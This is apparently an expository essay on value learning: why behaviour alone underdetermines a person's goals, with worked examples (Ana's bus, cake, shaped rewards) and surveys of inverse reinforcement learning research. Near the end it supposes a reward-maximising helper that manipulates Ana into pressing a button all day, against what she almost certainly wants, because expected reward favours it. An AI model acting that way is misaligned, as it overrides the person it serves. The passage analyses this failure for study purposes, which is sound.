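Watching Ana still can't change these odds, but when the observer knows only part of the policy, more data may change which program is shortest. Writing out the numbers 1, 2, 6 and 24 may be shorter than stating the rule for factorials, but for a long list the rule is shorter. Likewise, a lookup table might be the shortest account of one afternoon of Ana's life, but surely not of forty years of it. But the wrapper fits around whichever program is shortest, so the degenerate decompositions remain after every such change.

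Shah worried instead about the number of rivals. If $N$ decompositions are about as complex as the correct one, the correct one has about a $1/N$ chance of being the simplest, which is close to zero when $N$ is large. Kokotajlo answered that the simplest decomposition is not a random pick, because adding a small pointless twist to a good theory always makes it longer.

Which of them is right depends on how the number of rivals grows with their length. If each rival is 20 bits longer than the intended decomposition, about a million of them together have the same prior probability as it does. If the rivals are altered copies of the intended decomposition, it is still the most probable single one. If it is just one of many unrelated ways of dividing up the policy, there is no reason to expect it to be the most probable.

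### Would the argument refute physics?

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and this division has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void while the laws list everything that happens, or the initial conditions could contain the entire history while the laws do nothing. Both versions are short, because they can use the true laws to generate the history. The informal arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to physics, since the true laws are complicated, they contain information that the history doesn't, and physicists are still looking for them. Yet few people would conclude that simplicity doesn't help find the laws of physics.

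Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding a person's policy. Dividing the policy into goals and errors is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their job, but someone trying to find out what Ana wants would still have to choose how to divide her policy. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes taking Dennett's intentional stance to predict people from describing them in order to find out what would satisfy them.

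But besides making predictions, physicists want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and for that they need the right laws. Kokotajlo's example is whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the "laws" just list the actual history, they imply that nothing would have changed. So physicists, too, need the correct division and not just one that fits.

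Shah accepted this consequence. He thought that if we chose laws and initial conditions only by their length and their fit to the data, we probably couldn't rely on them for questions of this type. If we could, it would be because the universe really does run on a simple rule that stays the same whatever the starting state. He would be astonished if people's behaviour were driven by trying to maximise a reward function in their heads, so he expects the shortest program for a person's policy to have nothing to do with planners and rewards.

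Another participant in the discussion pointed to a difference in the evidence. A law of physics maps one state of the world to the next, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of it at work. A planner maps a whole reward function to a whole policy, and we observe only one policy from Ana, so we never see what the same planner would do with another reward function. This seems to me the strongest objection to the comparison with physics, although data on many people would weaken it if they planned in similar ways but wanted different things.

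### Biases as extra information

Armstrong also tried to show directly that the intended decomposition is longer. From a planner and a reward function, one can compute the agent's regret in every situation, which amounts to a full list $B$ of the agent's errors. The intended decomposition generates both $\pi$ and a complicated $B$. For the degenerate decompositions, the list is just the same number in every situation.

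He compared this to two zip files. One unpacks to a picture and a blank page, and the other to the same picture and a second, detailed picture. If the second picture contains anything that one couldn't work out from the first, the second file has to be larger.

A standard result about description length makes the comparison exact. Up to a constant,

$$K(\pi, B) = K(\pi) + K(B \mid \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy and the last term is the number of extra bits needed to get from that program to the list of errors. The intended decomposition can't be much shorter than $K(\pi, B)$. If the last term is large, Conjecture 9 is true.

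Kokotajlo objected that this assumes its conclusion. If the shortest program for the policy already consists of Ana's planner and her reward function, a short calculation gives her errors and the last term is close to zero. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but thought that people would probably have noticed such a simple route from behaviour to biases by now. That is weak evidence, because people have only had scattered samples of behaviour to work from, never a person's complete policy or the shortest program for it.

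Kokotajlo doesn't believe that the intended decomposition is the shortest program. He expects a mature science of the mind to explain behaviour by many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. He also expects people to argue about which components an AI should serve and which it should try to improve on. This expectation is probably a better reason for accepting Conjecture 9 than the ones in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper.

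Even so, it doesn't show how many extra bits the intended decomposition needs. Suppose the shortest program for Ana has a billion parts, and one of them works like a reward function that we could swap for another. Pointing to that part takes about 30 bits, well under the 100 bits for the wrapper in the example, so a preference for simplicity would select the intended decomposition. If her goals are instead spread over thousands of parts, and we have to specify how much each one counts, the description could easily take thousands of bits, and the preference would select the wrapper.

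Shah and his colleagues ran an experiment that is a rough, indirect test of whether simplicity is enough in practice, because neural networks tend to favour simple patterns. They trained a neural network to serve as the planner and learned a reward function alongside it, with no further assumptions, until the two together reproduced the behaviour of simulated people in small grid worlds. Shah told Filan that acting on the learned reward functions earned about zero on average, as one would expect from a reward function picked at random.

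The result is evidence against the hope that ordinary training will find the intended decomposition by itself. It is weaker evidence about Conjecture 9. The researchers had programmed the simulated people with a reward function and a planner, so the intended decomposition may well have been the shortest available, yet training still missed it. Armstrong's argument is about Kolmogorov complexity, and a neural network's bias towards simple patterns is at best a crude approximation of a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity.

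### Is the reversed goal a rival?

By Proposition 8, an explanation with the opposite reward function is only slightly more complex. The two may be the same explanation, though, which would make the result less alarming. Suppose a chess player wants to win and chooses the moves she thinks will help. In the reversed decomposition, her reward function values losing most, and her planner picks the moves that score worst by that function. She plays the same moves, apparently for the same reasons.

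Engineers often switch between these descriptions. A program that minimises cost does the same thing as one that maximises the negative of cost, and nobody thinks that rewriting it changes its purpose. If a goal is whatever the planner steers towards, the reversed decomposition also implies that the chess player's goal is to win, although it gives the label "reward" to a quantity she steers away from.

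We can check which way a planner steers by changing the reward function. For example, we can raise the reward for winning and see whether the planner produces more wins or fewer. The greedy planner pursues whatever has gained value, and the anti-greedy planner avoids it. On this definition, the double negative is the greedy decomposition in different notation, and the indifferent decomposition contains no goal.

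The definition doesn't rule out every account with the opposite goal. Ana's behaviour can be explained by her wanting cake or by her wanting to avoid it, and both accounts use planners that steer towards reward. They differ in what tempts her or what she forgets, and no change of notation turns one into the other. The reversed pair in Proposition 8 is usually a relabelling, but two accounts really do disagree when they combine opposite goals with different psychologies.

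Steering can also mislead in particular cases. Some athletes play worse the more a match matters to them. If the effect were strong enough, raising the value of winning would produce more defeats, and by the definition the athlete would want to lose. Most people would say that she wants to win but plays badly under pressure. They can say this because she mostly gets what she wants in the rest of her life. If she got less of everything the more she wanted it, it would be unclear what "wanting" meant.

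A relabelling can do harm if somebody treats the relabelled reward as what the agent wants. A helper that maximised the chess player's reversed reward function would help her to lose. A preference for simplicity does not prevent this, because "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are about equally long. Designers would have to specify whether the planner maximises or minimises, which takes perhaps one bit of information.

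The mathematician and AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a rule that deals with the sign in another way, by giving credit for competence. According to *PreDCA*, a blog post that summarises her proposal, the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ has the utility function $U$ is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\left[\,U(\pi') \geq U(\pi)\,\right]}.$$

A utility function expresses a goal numerically, much like a reward function. The numerator is the simplicity prior for the goal alone, and the denominator is the share of randomly chosen policies $\pi'$ that would achieve the goal at least as well as the agent does.

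Suppose one random policy in a billion plays chess at least as well as our player. Dividing the score of "she wants to win" by that share multiplies it by a billion. Almost any random policy would be at least as good at losing as she is, so the same step barely changes the score of "she wants to lose". Since the two goals take about the same number of bits to describe, "she wants to win" scores about a billion times higher.

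The rule also avoids the degenerate decompositions. Every policy achieves the all-zero goal equally well, so achieving it earns no credit. The goal of following one's exact policy is hard to satisfy by chance, but it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does. *PreDCA* compares attributing this goal to an agent with saying that a table is very good at being exactly the table it is.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about whether behaviour alone can be enough to attribute a utility function. Her rule doesn't contradict their theorems, though, because it uses more than simplicity. It also assumes that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, which is an assumption about the planner. That assumption is sensible for a strong chess player, but it favours the wrong goal for someone who reliably misses a bus she wants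 to catch.

### What a different language would change

Propositions 7 and 8 are theorems about any language in which the basic constructions are short, and neither Kokotajlo nor Shah disputes them in that form. Conjecture 9 is unproven, and it could be false for some agents and true for others, because a simulated person with a programmed reward function may have a very short intended decomposition while a real person does not.

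Even a complete description of Ana's brain wouldn't be enough to determine the odds, because description lengths also depend on the language. If the intended decomposition is 100 bits shorter than the alternative, a language that is slightly inefficient at expressing planners could erase that difference. If it is 9,900 bits longer, only a language with thousands of bits of human psychology already built in could make it as short.

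Armstrong thinks that people have something like such a language. People understand each other through a theory of mind, the ability to see others as having beliefs and desires. He says this ability makes it simple to split behaviour into goals and mistakes, which would be complicated without it. We can't switch the ability off, so the split always feels simple to us. Two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate decompositions, he says, but others almost as bad would take their place. Ruling those out would take more information, and by the time someone had added enough, he argues, they would have specified the intended decomposition by hand.

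Kokotajlo gives a case where simplicity does seem to guide our judgement. Someone says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives it where his friends can see, and picks charities that achieve nothing. We could believe him and find a separate excuse for each of these facts, or we could suppose that he wants his friends to think he cares, which explains them all. Many people would choose the second explanation because it is simpler.

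"He wants his friends to think he cares" is a short, simple explanation in English because English speakers already know what wanting, friendship and showing off are. In an ordinary programming language, someone would first have to define these concepts, and they could not tell from the man's behaviour whether their definitions were correct.

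## How far assumptions about rationality narrow down the goal

If neither behaviour nor simplicity settles what Ana wants, an observer has to assume something about her. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for an assumption about what counts as a goal or an error, when observation cannot supply the answer. One example is that Ana always plans perfectly. Another is that what she says on a quiet Sunday is a better guide to her goals than what she does on a Monday morning. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and what mistakes that person makes.

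A strict assumption about how people plan leaves fewer goals consistent with their behaviour than a lax one does, but it is more likely to be false. The number of goals that remain if people plan as assumed therefore matters, and so does how wrong the inferred goal can be if they don't.

### Perfect planning

If Ana always takes the best action for her goal, she can't want to catch the bus, because she would then leave at 8:00, which she doesn't. But she may want nothing at all. If every action has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including hers. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell noted that the same policy is usually optimal for many reward functions. As a heuristic, they suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin.

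Anyone can exclude the constant reward by hand. Reward shaping, a trick that Ng and others described in 1999, is harder to spot. Give each situation a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and change the reward for each step to

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{state}).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose Ana can walk from home to the bus stop and ride from there to work, where the trip ends. Getting to work is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose also that the bus stop has a potential of 5, and that home and work each have a potential of 0.

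| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bus stop | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Bus stop to work | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Bus stop back home | 0 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |

From home, the trip to work is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. Walking to the stop and back is worth 0 under both. Ana appears to like bus stops under the shaped reward function, but the penalty for leaving one cancels the reward for reaching it, so her choices stay the same.

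### Letting the observer design the surroundings

An observer who can change the agent's surroundings learns much more. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh give a procedure for an observer who can arrange any surroundings and an agent whose reward depends only on which state it is in. The observer first finds the best state through a knockout tournament, offering the agent choices between pairs of states and keeping the preferred state from each pair. One experiment can compare many pairs, so each round halves the number of states left. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

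The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent prefers the state to a 50% chance of the best, the next gamble offers a 75% chance, and so on until the agent is nearly indifferent. The final percentage is the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With a thousand states and a precision of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 27 experiments. It recovers the rewards except for their units and zero point, which don't affect the agent's choices.

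Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could move only the walls of a maze. One of the maze's 100 squares was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried over a thousand ways of guessing the rewards from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5, on average, on the square it guessed worst.

The procedure works only if the agent chooses well. If Ana overrates small chances of winning, the observer will misread that error as a sign that she places little value on what she gambled away.

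### Planning with random slips

Most later methods have allowed for mistakes by assuming noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q},$$

where $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action, if it acts optimally from then on, and $\beta$ says how reliably it picks the better option. At $\beta = 10$, an agent that gains 0.35 by leaving at 8:00 does so on 97% of mornings. If it gained only 0.05, it would do so on 62%.

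Slips of this kind make the goal easier to infer, because their frequency shows how much the agent cares about avoiding them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains ambiguous. If we assume the agent plans perfectly, its behaviour can't rule out any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions optimal. Assuming noisy rationality instead rules out all changes except shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing their average.

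The reward functions that remain under noisy rationality all rank policies in the same order, so a helper could safely use any of them in the same surroundings, but not always in new ones. Suppose Ana gets a seat on the bus half the time. She may value a ride at 1 whether she sits or stands, or value sitting at 100 and standing at −98. The average is 1 either way, so she behaves the same. On a new line where everyone stands, a helper would advise her very differently depending on which goal it assumed. Skalse and colleagues prove that the data can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new surroundings work differently. This problem does not arise if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and not on what follows.

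Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a close relative of noisy rationality, in which the agent gets a bonus of strength $\lambda$ for keeping its choices varied. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance, they choose an arbitrary number $v(s)$ for each state and set

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right],$$

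where $s'$ is the next state. This reward function always yields $\pi$. The last two terms are shaping again, with $-v$ as the potential. With three states and four actions in each, a reward function has 12 numbers, the policy fixes 9 of them, and 3 remain free.

Observing an agent pursue the same goal under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, removes this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that either exactly one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant, or none does. If none does, either the assumption about the planner was false or the goal differed between the two cases. An observer who allows every planner can never discover this, because by Theorem 1 some planner fits any behaviour.

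### When people don't plan as assumed

Ana's lateness shows how badly assuming noisy rationality can mislead. An observer knows how often each departure time catches the bus, assumes $\beta = 10$, and starts with even odds on whether she wants to catch it. Under these assumptions, she is 33 times as likely to leave at 8:10 if she wants to miss the bus as if she wants to catch it. After ten such mornings, the odds are more than $10^{15}$ to 1 that she wants to miss it. If she has misjudged the walk, more data makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

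In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless. If a method assumes perfect planning, no departure from that assumption is safe. If it assumes noisy rationality, a wrong value of $\beta$ does no harm, and the method still finds the right optimal actions for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever other mistakes she makes. This guarantee doesn't cover Ana, because the action she takes most often is a mistake.

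The discount factor is a bigger problem. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that an error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can produce a large error in the inferred goal. The same holds for small errors about how actions change the world. Two years earlier, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a nearly correct goal.

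The bus stop shows how this can happen. Let Ana's true discount factor be 0.89, while the observer assumes 0.9. She goes to work, as before. Under the observer's assumption, this fits the plain reward function, but it also fits a shaped one in which the bus stop has a potential of 200. In the shaped version, walking to the stop earns 180, each further step spent standing there costs 20, and leaving for work costs 190. Here are the values from home:

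| Plan | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to work | 180 − 0.9 × 190 = 9 | 180 − 0.89 × 190 = 10.9 |
| Stand at the stop for ever | 180 − 0.9 × 20/0.1 = 0 | 180 − 0.89 × 20/0.11 = 18.2 |

A helper who inferred the shaped reward function and then used Ana's true discount factor would advise her to stand at the bus stop for the rest of her life.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the observed policy can reverse the inferred goal. For example, a noisily rational agent with a faint preference for one of two buttons might press it 50.5% of the time. An agent with an equally faint preference for the other button would press the first one 49.5% of the time. Their goals are exact opposites, but an observer estimating the policy from a few hundred presses could easily confuse them.

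These are worst cases. Hardly anyone is that close to indifferent about everything, and a potential of 200 is an odd thing to attribute to a commuter. Skalse and Abate point out that knowing more about the goal can rule out such examples. For instance, if only one kind of step has any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't make the inferred optimal policy worse. In the example, only the plain reward for arriving at work would remain. But the observer then needs to know that Ana's goal is that simple, and she may also care about sleep, money and her colleagues.

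### Naming the bias

Another approach is to describe a specific error and infer its strength together with the goal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in 2015. They used Bayesian inference on simulated agents with false beliefs, short planning horizons or hyperbolic discounting, and estimated the agents' preferences at the same time. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward $r$ that is $t$ hours away counts as

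$$\frac{r}{1+kt},$$

so its value rises steeply as it gets close. This can make someone's preferences change with the clock.

Suppose Ana has to choose between a slice of cake at 8 p.m. and a good night's sleep from 9 p.m., because she sleeps badly after cake. Let the cake be worth 6, the sleep 10, and $k$ be 1. At 5 p.m. the cake counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the sleep as 10/5 = 2, so she declines the cake. At 8 p.m. the cake counts as 6 and the sleep as 10/2 = 5, so she eats it.

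An observer can work backwards from Ana's choices to what she values. No constant discount factor explains both choices, which rules out the perfect planner if her tastes have not changed. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k = 1$, the cake must be worth between 0.5 and 0.8 times as much as the night. Other values of $k$ change the lower limit a good deal, but for every $k$ the cake is worth less than the night. So within this family of planners, two choices are enough to establish that Ana values the night more than the cake.

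The answer depends on the family, though. Perhaps Ana doesn't discount at all but, when she isn't hungry, underestimates how much she will enjoy cake. If the cake is really worth 12 and she imagines only half of that at 5 p.m., she declines it then (6 against 10) and eats it at 8 p.m. (12 against 10). In that case her mistake was to decline, and a helper should bring the cake. Both errors are common. A designer who modelled only discounting would have decided that Ana's judgement is better at 5 p.m. than at 8 p.m.

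### The same problem in economics

Economists have long faced this choice, because they judge policies by whether people get what they want. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without a theory of people's mistakes. One option counts as better for a person than another if she never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Since Ana picks the good night at 5 p.m. and the cake at 8 p.m., neither counts as better. If she never picks a stale biscuit when cake is available, the cake counts as better than the biscuit.

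This avoids deciding which Ana knows best, but it gives no guidance in the cases where a helper most needs it. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard some choices, for example when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Discarding a choice can settle a case that was open before, but it requires a judgement about what counts as a misunderstanding.

Cao and colleagues' formula works for every discount factor from 0 up to 1, so one person's policy in one setting can't reveal how patient she is. Economists also know this problem, because they often model careers, savings or machine repairs as a series of choices by someone who looks ahead, and try to work out her payoffs. Cao and colleagues mention a similar result that Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. Someone who pays into a pension may be thinking of her old age, or she may care only about the present and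 enjoy the act of saving. If the government announced that it would confiscate all pensions in ten years, she would stop in the first case and carry on in the second.

Such an announcement would help separate the two, provided it doesn't change how pleasant saving feels today. Otherwise economists have to take the discount factor from other studies, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates vary widely.

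### Learning the biases from examples

A designer could have a machine learn an agent's biases instead of specifying them by hand. In a 2019 study, Rohin Shah and his colleagues trained a planner and a reward function together, and they also tried adding two assumptions.

One assumption was that the simulated people's rewards were known in some tasks. A neural network learned from those tasks how rewards turn into behaviour. For a new task, the researchers kept this learned planner fixed and adjusted the reward function until the network reproduced what the person did. The other assumption was that people are close to noisily rational. In this case no rewards were known, but the network was first trained to imitate a nearly optimal planner and then adapted to the observed behaviour.

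The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but a neural network only approximates planning, and the researchers found that this approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for the time being, designers would have to combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases. Real people are likely to be harder to model because their biases are less tidy.

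More recent work mostly keeps some assumption about rationality but relaxes it in one place. *Supervised Reward Inference* drops the separate planner and trains a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) treats people as careful about some features of a task and careless about others. If Ana sets the table with the cake at the very edge, for example, her demonstration is weak evidence of whether she minds cake on the floor. If the robot suspects that she overlooked a feature, it asks her to demonstrate the task again with that feature in mind. It then gives the new demonstration a high $\beta$ for that feature and a low one for the rest. The method assumes that the request changes what she attends to but not what she wants.

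Chatbots trained on people's ratings raise the same issue, since raters have biases too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that lower $\beta$ for every rating given in a situation that tends to mislead people, because they also discount the ratings of those who weren't misled. The paper proposes varying $\beta$ with the particular feedback, but this requires telling biased ratings from sound ones, which is the original problem.

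*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only a limit on how much each person loses through errors, without modelling the errors themselves. Ana's regret is 0.35 per morning if she wants to catch the bus and 0 if she wants to miss it, so with a limit of 0.4, both goals remain possible. If Ben, who leaves at 8:00, loses at most 0.1, he must want to catch the bus, because he would be losing 0.35 if he wanted to miss it. If Ana and Ben have the same goal, she wants to catch it too, and her lateness is a mistake.

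The paper proves that data like this can recover the rewards that fit a perfect planner, if at least one demonstrator is close enough to optimal or the demonstrators together cover enough of the task. Assuming a shared goal is modest and useful for a team of workers doing the same job. It is much less plausible for people's private lives, where the question may be whether Ana and Ben want the same thing. The limits also matter, because if someone had set Ana's limit at 0.1, no shared goal would have fitted, and the observer would have concluded from her behaviour alone that she wants to miss the bus.

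### Would a few obvious assumptions do?

Armstrong expects bad decompositions to keep turning up until the designers write in the answer by hand. The reader who argued with him about the sandwich and the knife tried to list a few assumptions. They proposed scoring each decomposition on how well it predicts what people do and avoid doing, whether its reward function gives high values to what they do and low values to what they don't, and how simple both parts are.

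The knife example passes this test easily because people don't stab themselves. Ana's bus example fails because she leaves at 8:10 every day, so a reward function that values leaving at 8:10 scores higher. In its purest form, the second requirement selects the degenerate reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does, and only the preference for simplicity counts against that function.

Another commenter suggested requiring that the planner run quickly and achieve its goal much better than chance, but then noticed that this tends to pick out intermediate goals. Someone who wants to send her children to university spends years earning money, so "she wants money" is a simple goal that she pursues well. The requirement also assumes that people aren't making their own future worse. If they were, we would infer that they want the bad future.

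These two attempts support Armstrong, but Amin and Singh's theorem is evidence against the general pattern he describes. The assumption that a person always chooses what is best for her is short, yet in well-chosen environments it leaves only one possible goal, apart from units and zero point. Cao and colleagues get almost the same result by assuming random slips and using two environments. So a short assumption can be enough to determine the goal. But these short assumptions are false of people, and Skalse and Abate's results show that a false assumption can determine the wrong goal. Armstrong's claim looks much stronger if it is about assumptions that are both sufficient and true.

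The missing information may also not have to be written by hand. *Supervised Reward Inference* points out that Evans and his colleagues found people readily allow for one another's errors when judging what someone wants. Machines could learn to do this from labelled examples, as they learned to recognise faces without anyone defining a face. The labels would still reflect the labellers' opinions, though nobody would have to list them.

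How accurate the result must be depends on what the helper can do. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one that can manipulate people. Suppose it could turn Ana into someone who presses a button all day. It is 99% sure that this would override her real goal, and gives a 1% chance to the view that the new Ana is rational and the button is what she then wants. Left alone, she can achieve at most 10. If manipulated, she achieves 1,000 on the unlikely view and 9 on the likely one, so the expected value is

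$$0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 9 = 18.9.$$

A helper that maximises expected reward would go ahead, even though she almost certainly doesn't want this. For a robot that only decides whether to serve cake, 99% certainty would be plenty.

Data can rule out some false assumptions without anyone's judgement, as when Ana's change of mind about the cake ruled out a constant discount factor. But the data doesn't determine which assumption should replace the false one. Ana may discount hyperbolically, or she may have underestimated how much she would enjoy the cake. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but they have different implications for whether she should have had the slice.

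## How a world model comes to describe something as an agent

A world model may end up with agent variables even if its designers built in nothing about goals. The model only has to predict what Ana does, and stating her goal can be a very short way to predict many of her actions.

Suppose Ana's town has 1,000 street corners, and from each one she can walk in four directions. A table of the direction she would take from each corner to get to work needs 2 bits per corner, or 2,000 bits. Naming the corner where she works takes about 10 bits. The shorter description also needs a route-finding program, but the same program works for her trips to the dentist and for everyone else in town. If roadworks close a street, the table will be wrong at the corners nearby, but the program can find a new path to the same destination.

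Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, built a model that works this way. It infers an agent's goal from the agent's movements, then uses that goal to predict what the agent will do when its surroundings change.

### Inverse planning

Planning goes from a goal to actions. Inverse planning goes from actions back to a goal, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{surroundings}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{surroundings}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{surroundings}).$$

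*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals this way. In its model, the agent is noisily rational and incurs a penalty for every step, so it usually takes the route to its goal with the smallest total penalty.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked destinations. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading to one of the three. Now and then the animation paused, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall, participants lowered their rating for the destination that was quickest to reach through the gap. The model made the same inference, since an alien going there would probably have taken the short cut.

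A version of the model that gave the alien one fixed goal correlated at 0.82 with people's ratings, and a version that let the goal change correlated at 0.97. A crude rule that used only the alien's latest move did nearly as well, at 0.96, because most of the paths headed clearly toward one destination.

The researchers had scripted the dots' paths, so the dots had no actual goals for people to identify. The experiment therefore shows that inverse planning comes close to the goals people attribute, but it does not show whether people correctly identify the goals that drive an agent.

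In the model, the alien's beliefs also match the real layout of the maze. If Ana walks the long way round because she wrongly thinks the gap is closed, the model can only explain her detour as noise or a different goal. Baker and colleagues sketch an extension with separate variables for beliefs, which would allow the correct explanation but also add more incorrect ones.

### Agent or device

The participants knew from the instructions that the dot was an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give an algorithm for working out whether to treat something as an agent in the first place. It compares two kinds of description. A device responds to its inputs by a rule, and an agent acts so as to achieve a goal. If the two kinds start with even odds,

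$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same average over the devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead, which still allows about $10^{14}$ different devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a wrong step some unknown fraction of the time.

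When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of $e^{-11.31}$ under the agent descriptions and $e^{-18.16}$ under the device descriptions. That gives odds of $e^{6.85}$, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent. When a triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. The odds still favoured an agent when a triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so competence wasn't essential.

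In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the device explanation won easily. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent explanation won by an even larger margin. The path was the same in both cases, so the result depended on which kinds of agent they included.

A good score for the agent description also shows little about what is inside the system. One of their examples is the part of the go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. Mechanically it is a reactive device, but describing it that way means listing a huge number of weights. The description "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally short.

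Under a pure simplicity prior, describing something as an agent can never be favoured by much over describing it as a device. A program that takes any agent's goal and computes its actions is itself a device, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program. The same reasoning shows why degenerate decompositions are close to the minimum length. Orseau and colleagues note that penalising running time greatly weakens this argument.

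None of the agents in the grid follows a false map or tries to avoid balloons. The algorithm can conclude that something is an agent without comparing the competing psychological explanations that make Ana hard to interpret.

### What a bias costs in bits

Those rivals can be compared with a two-part code, which charges an explanation for its own length and for whatever it fails to predict:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{length of the model} + \text{length of the data, given the model}.$$

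Take a long record of choices in which Ana either leaves somewhere in time for her next appointment or stays too long. The basic model is that she wants to be punctual and slips at random. It gives a probability of 80% to one option each time, and is right 80% of the time. Recording what she actually did then takes, per choice,

$$0.8 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.8} + 0.2 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.2} = 0.722 \text{ bits}.$$

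Suppose the description also says that Ana thinks every walk is ten minutes shorter than it is. If stating this bias takes 150 bits and raises the accuracy to 90%, each choice takes 0.469 bits to encode, which is 0.253 bits fewer than without the bias. The bits saved make up for the 150 bits added after $150 / 0.253 \approx 593$ choices.

An extra desire can also explain Ana's choices. Perhaps she judges walks perfectly well but likes to stay another ten minutes wherever she is. If this desire also takes 150 bits to describe and predicts the same choices, the totals are as follows, excluding the length of the basic model, which all three share.

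| Choices on record | Random slips only | With the bias | With the extra desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 197 | 197 |
| 593 | 428 | 428 | 428 |
| 5,000 | 3,610 | 2,495 | 2,495 |

With 100 choices on record, adding either the bias or the desire takes more bits than it saves. With 5,000, the simplicity prior overwhelmingly favours adding one of them over treating Ana's lateness as random slips. But a longer record doesn't help decide between the bias and the desire. In practice one of them might be a few bits shorter, but which one could depend on the programming language.

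Preferring simpler models rules out complications that explain nothing, such as a second bias that leaves the predictions unchanged. But it can also leave out a real bias that rarely matters. If the bias affects only one choice in a hundred, and including it improves those predictions by the same amount, it takes about 59,300 choices for the better predictions to outweigh the added length of the model. Until then, the shortest model treats the bias's effects as noise. That can distort the inferred goal too, because under a noisily rational model, frequent slips suggest that Ana cares little about the outcome.

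A model that is confidently wrong corrects itself sooner. If it gives 80% to one option and Ana takes the other 90% of the time, encoding each choice takes 2.12 bits on average, and a 150-bit correction saves more bits than it adds after about 91 choices. But the code length depends only on how often and how badly predictions fail, not on how much the choice matters. A wrong prediction about which mug Ana uses can add as many bits as one about whether she signs a mortgage. She will use a mug thousands of times and sign perhaps two mortgages, so the model may learn her taste in mugs long before it learns what mistakes she makes with debt.

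People seem to make a similar trade between noise and added detail. In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 23 participants up to four paths by the same alien and asked which route it would take from a new starting point. When the alien had made a large detour through the same square from several directions, participants expected it to go through that square again, as though it had an errand there. When an obstacle explained the detour, they didn't. A model that allowed one errand on the way correlated with their answers at 0.96, while the model with a single fixed goal correlated at about zero. However, the experiment compared an errand only with noise, and not with a mistake such as a false belief that the direct way was blocked.

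### One planner for many people

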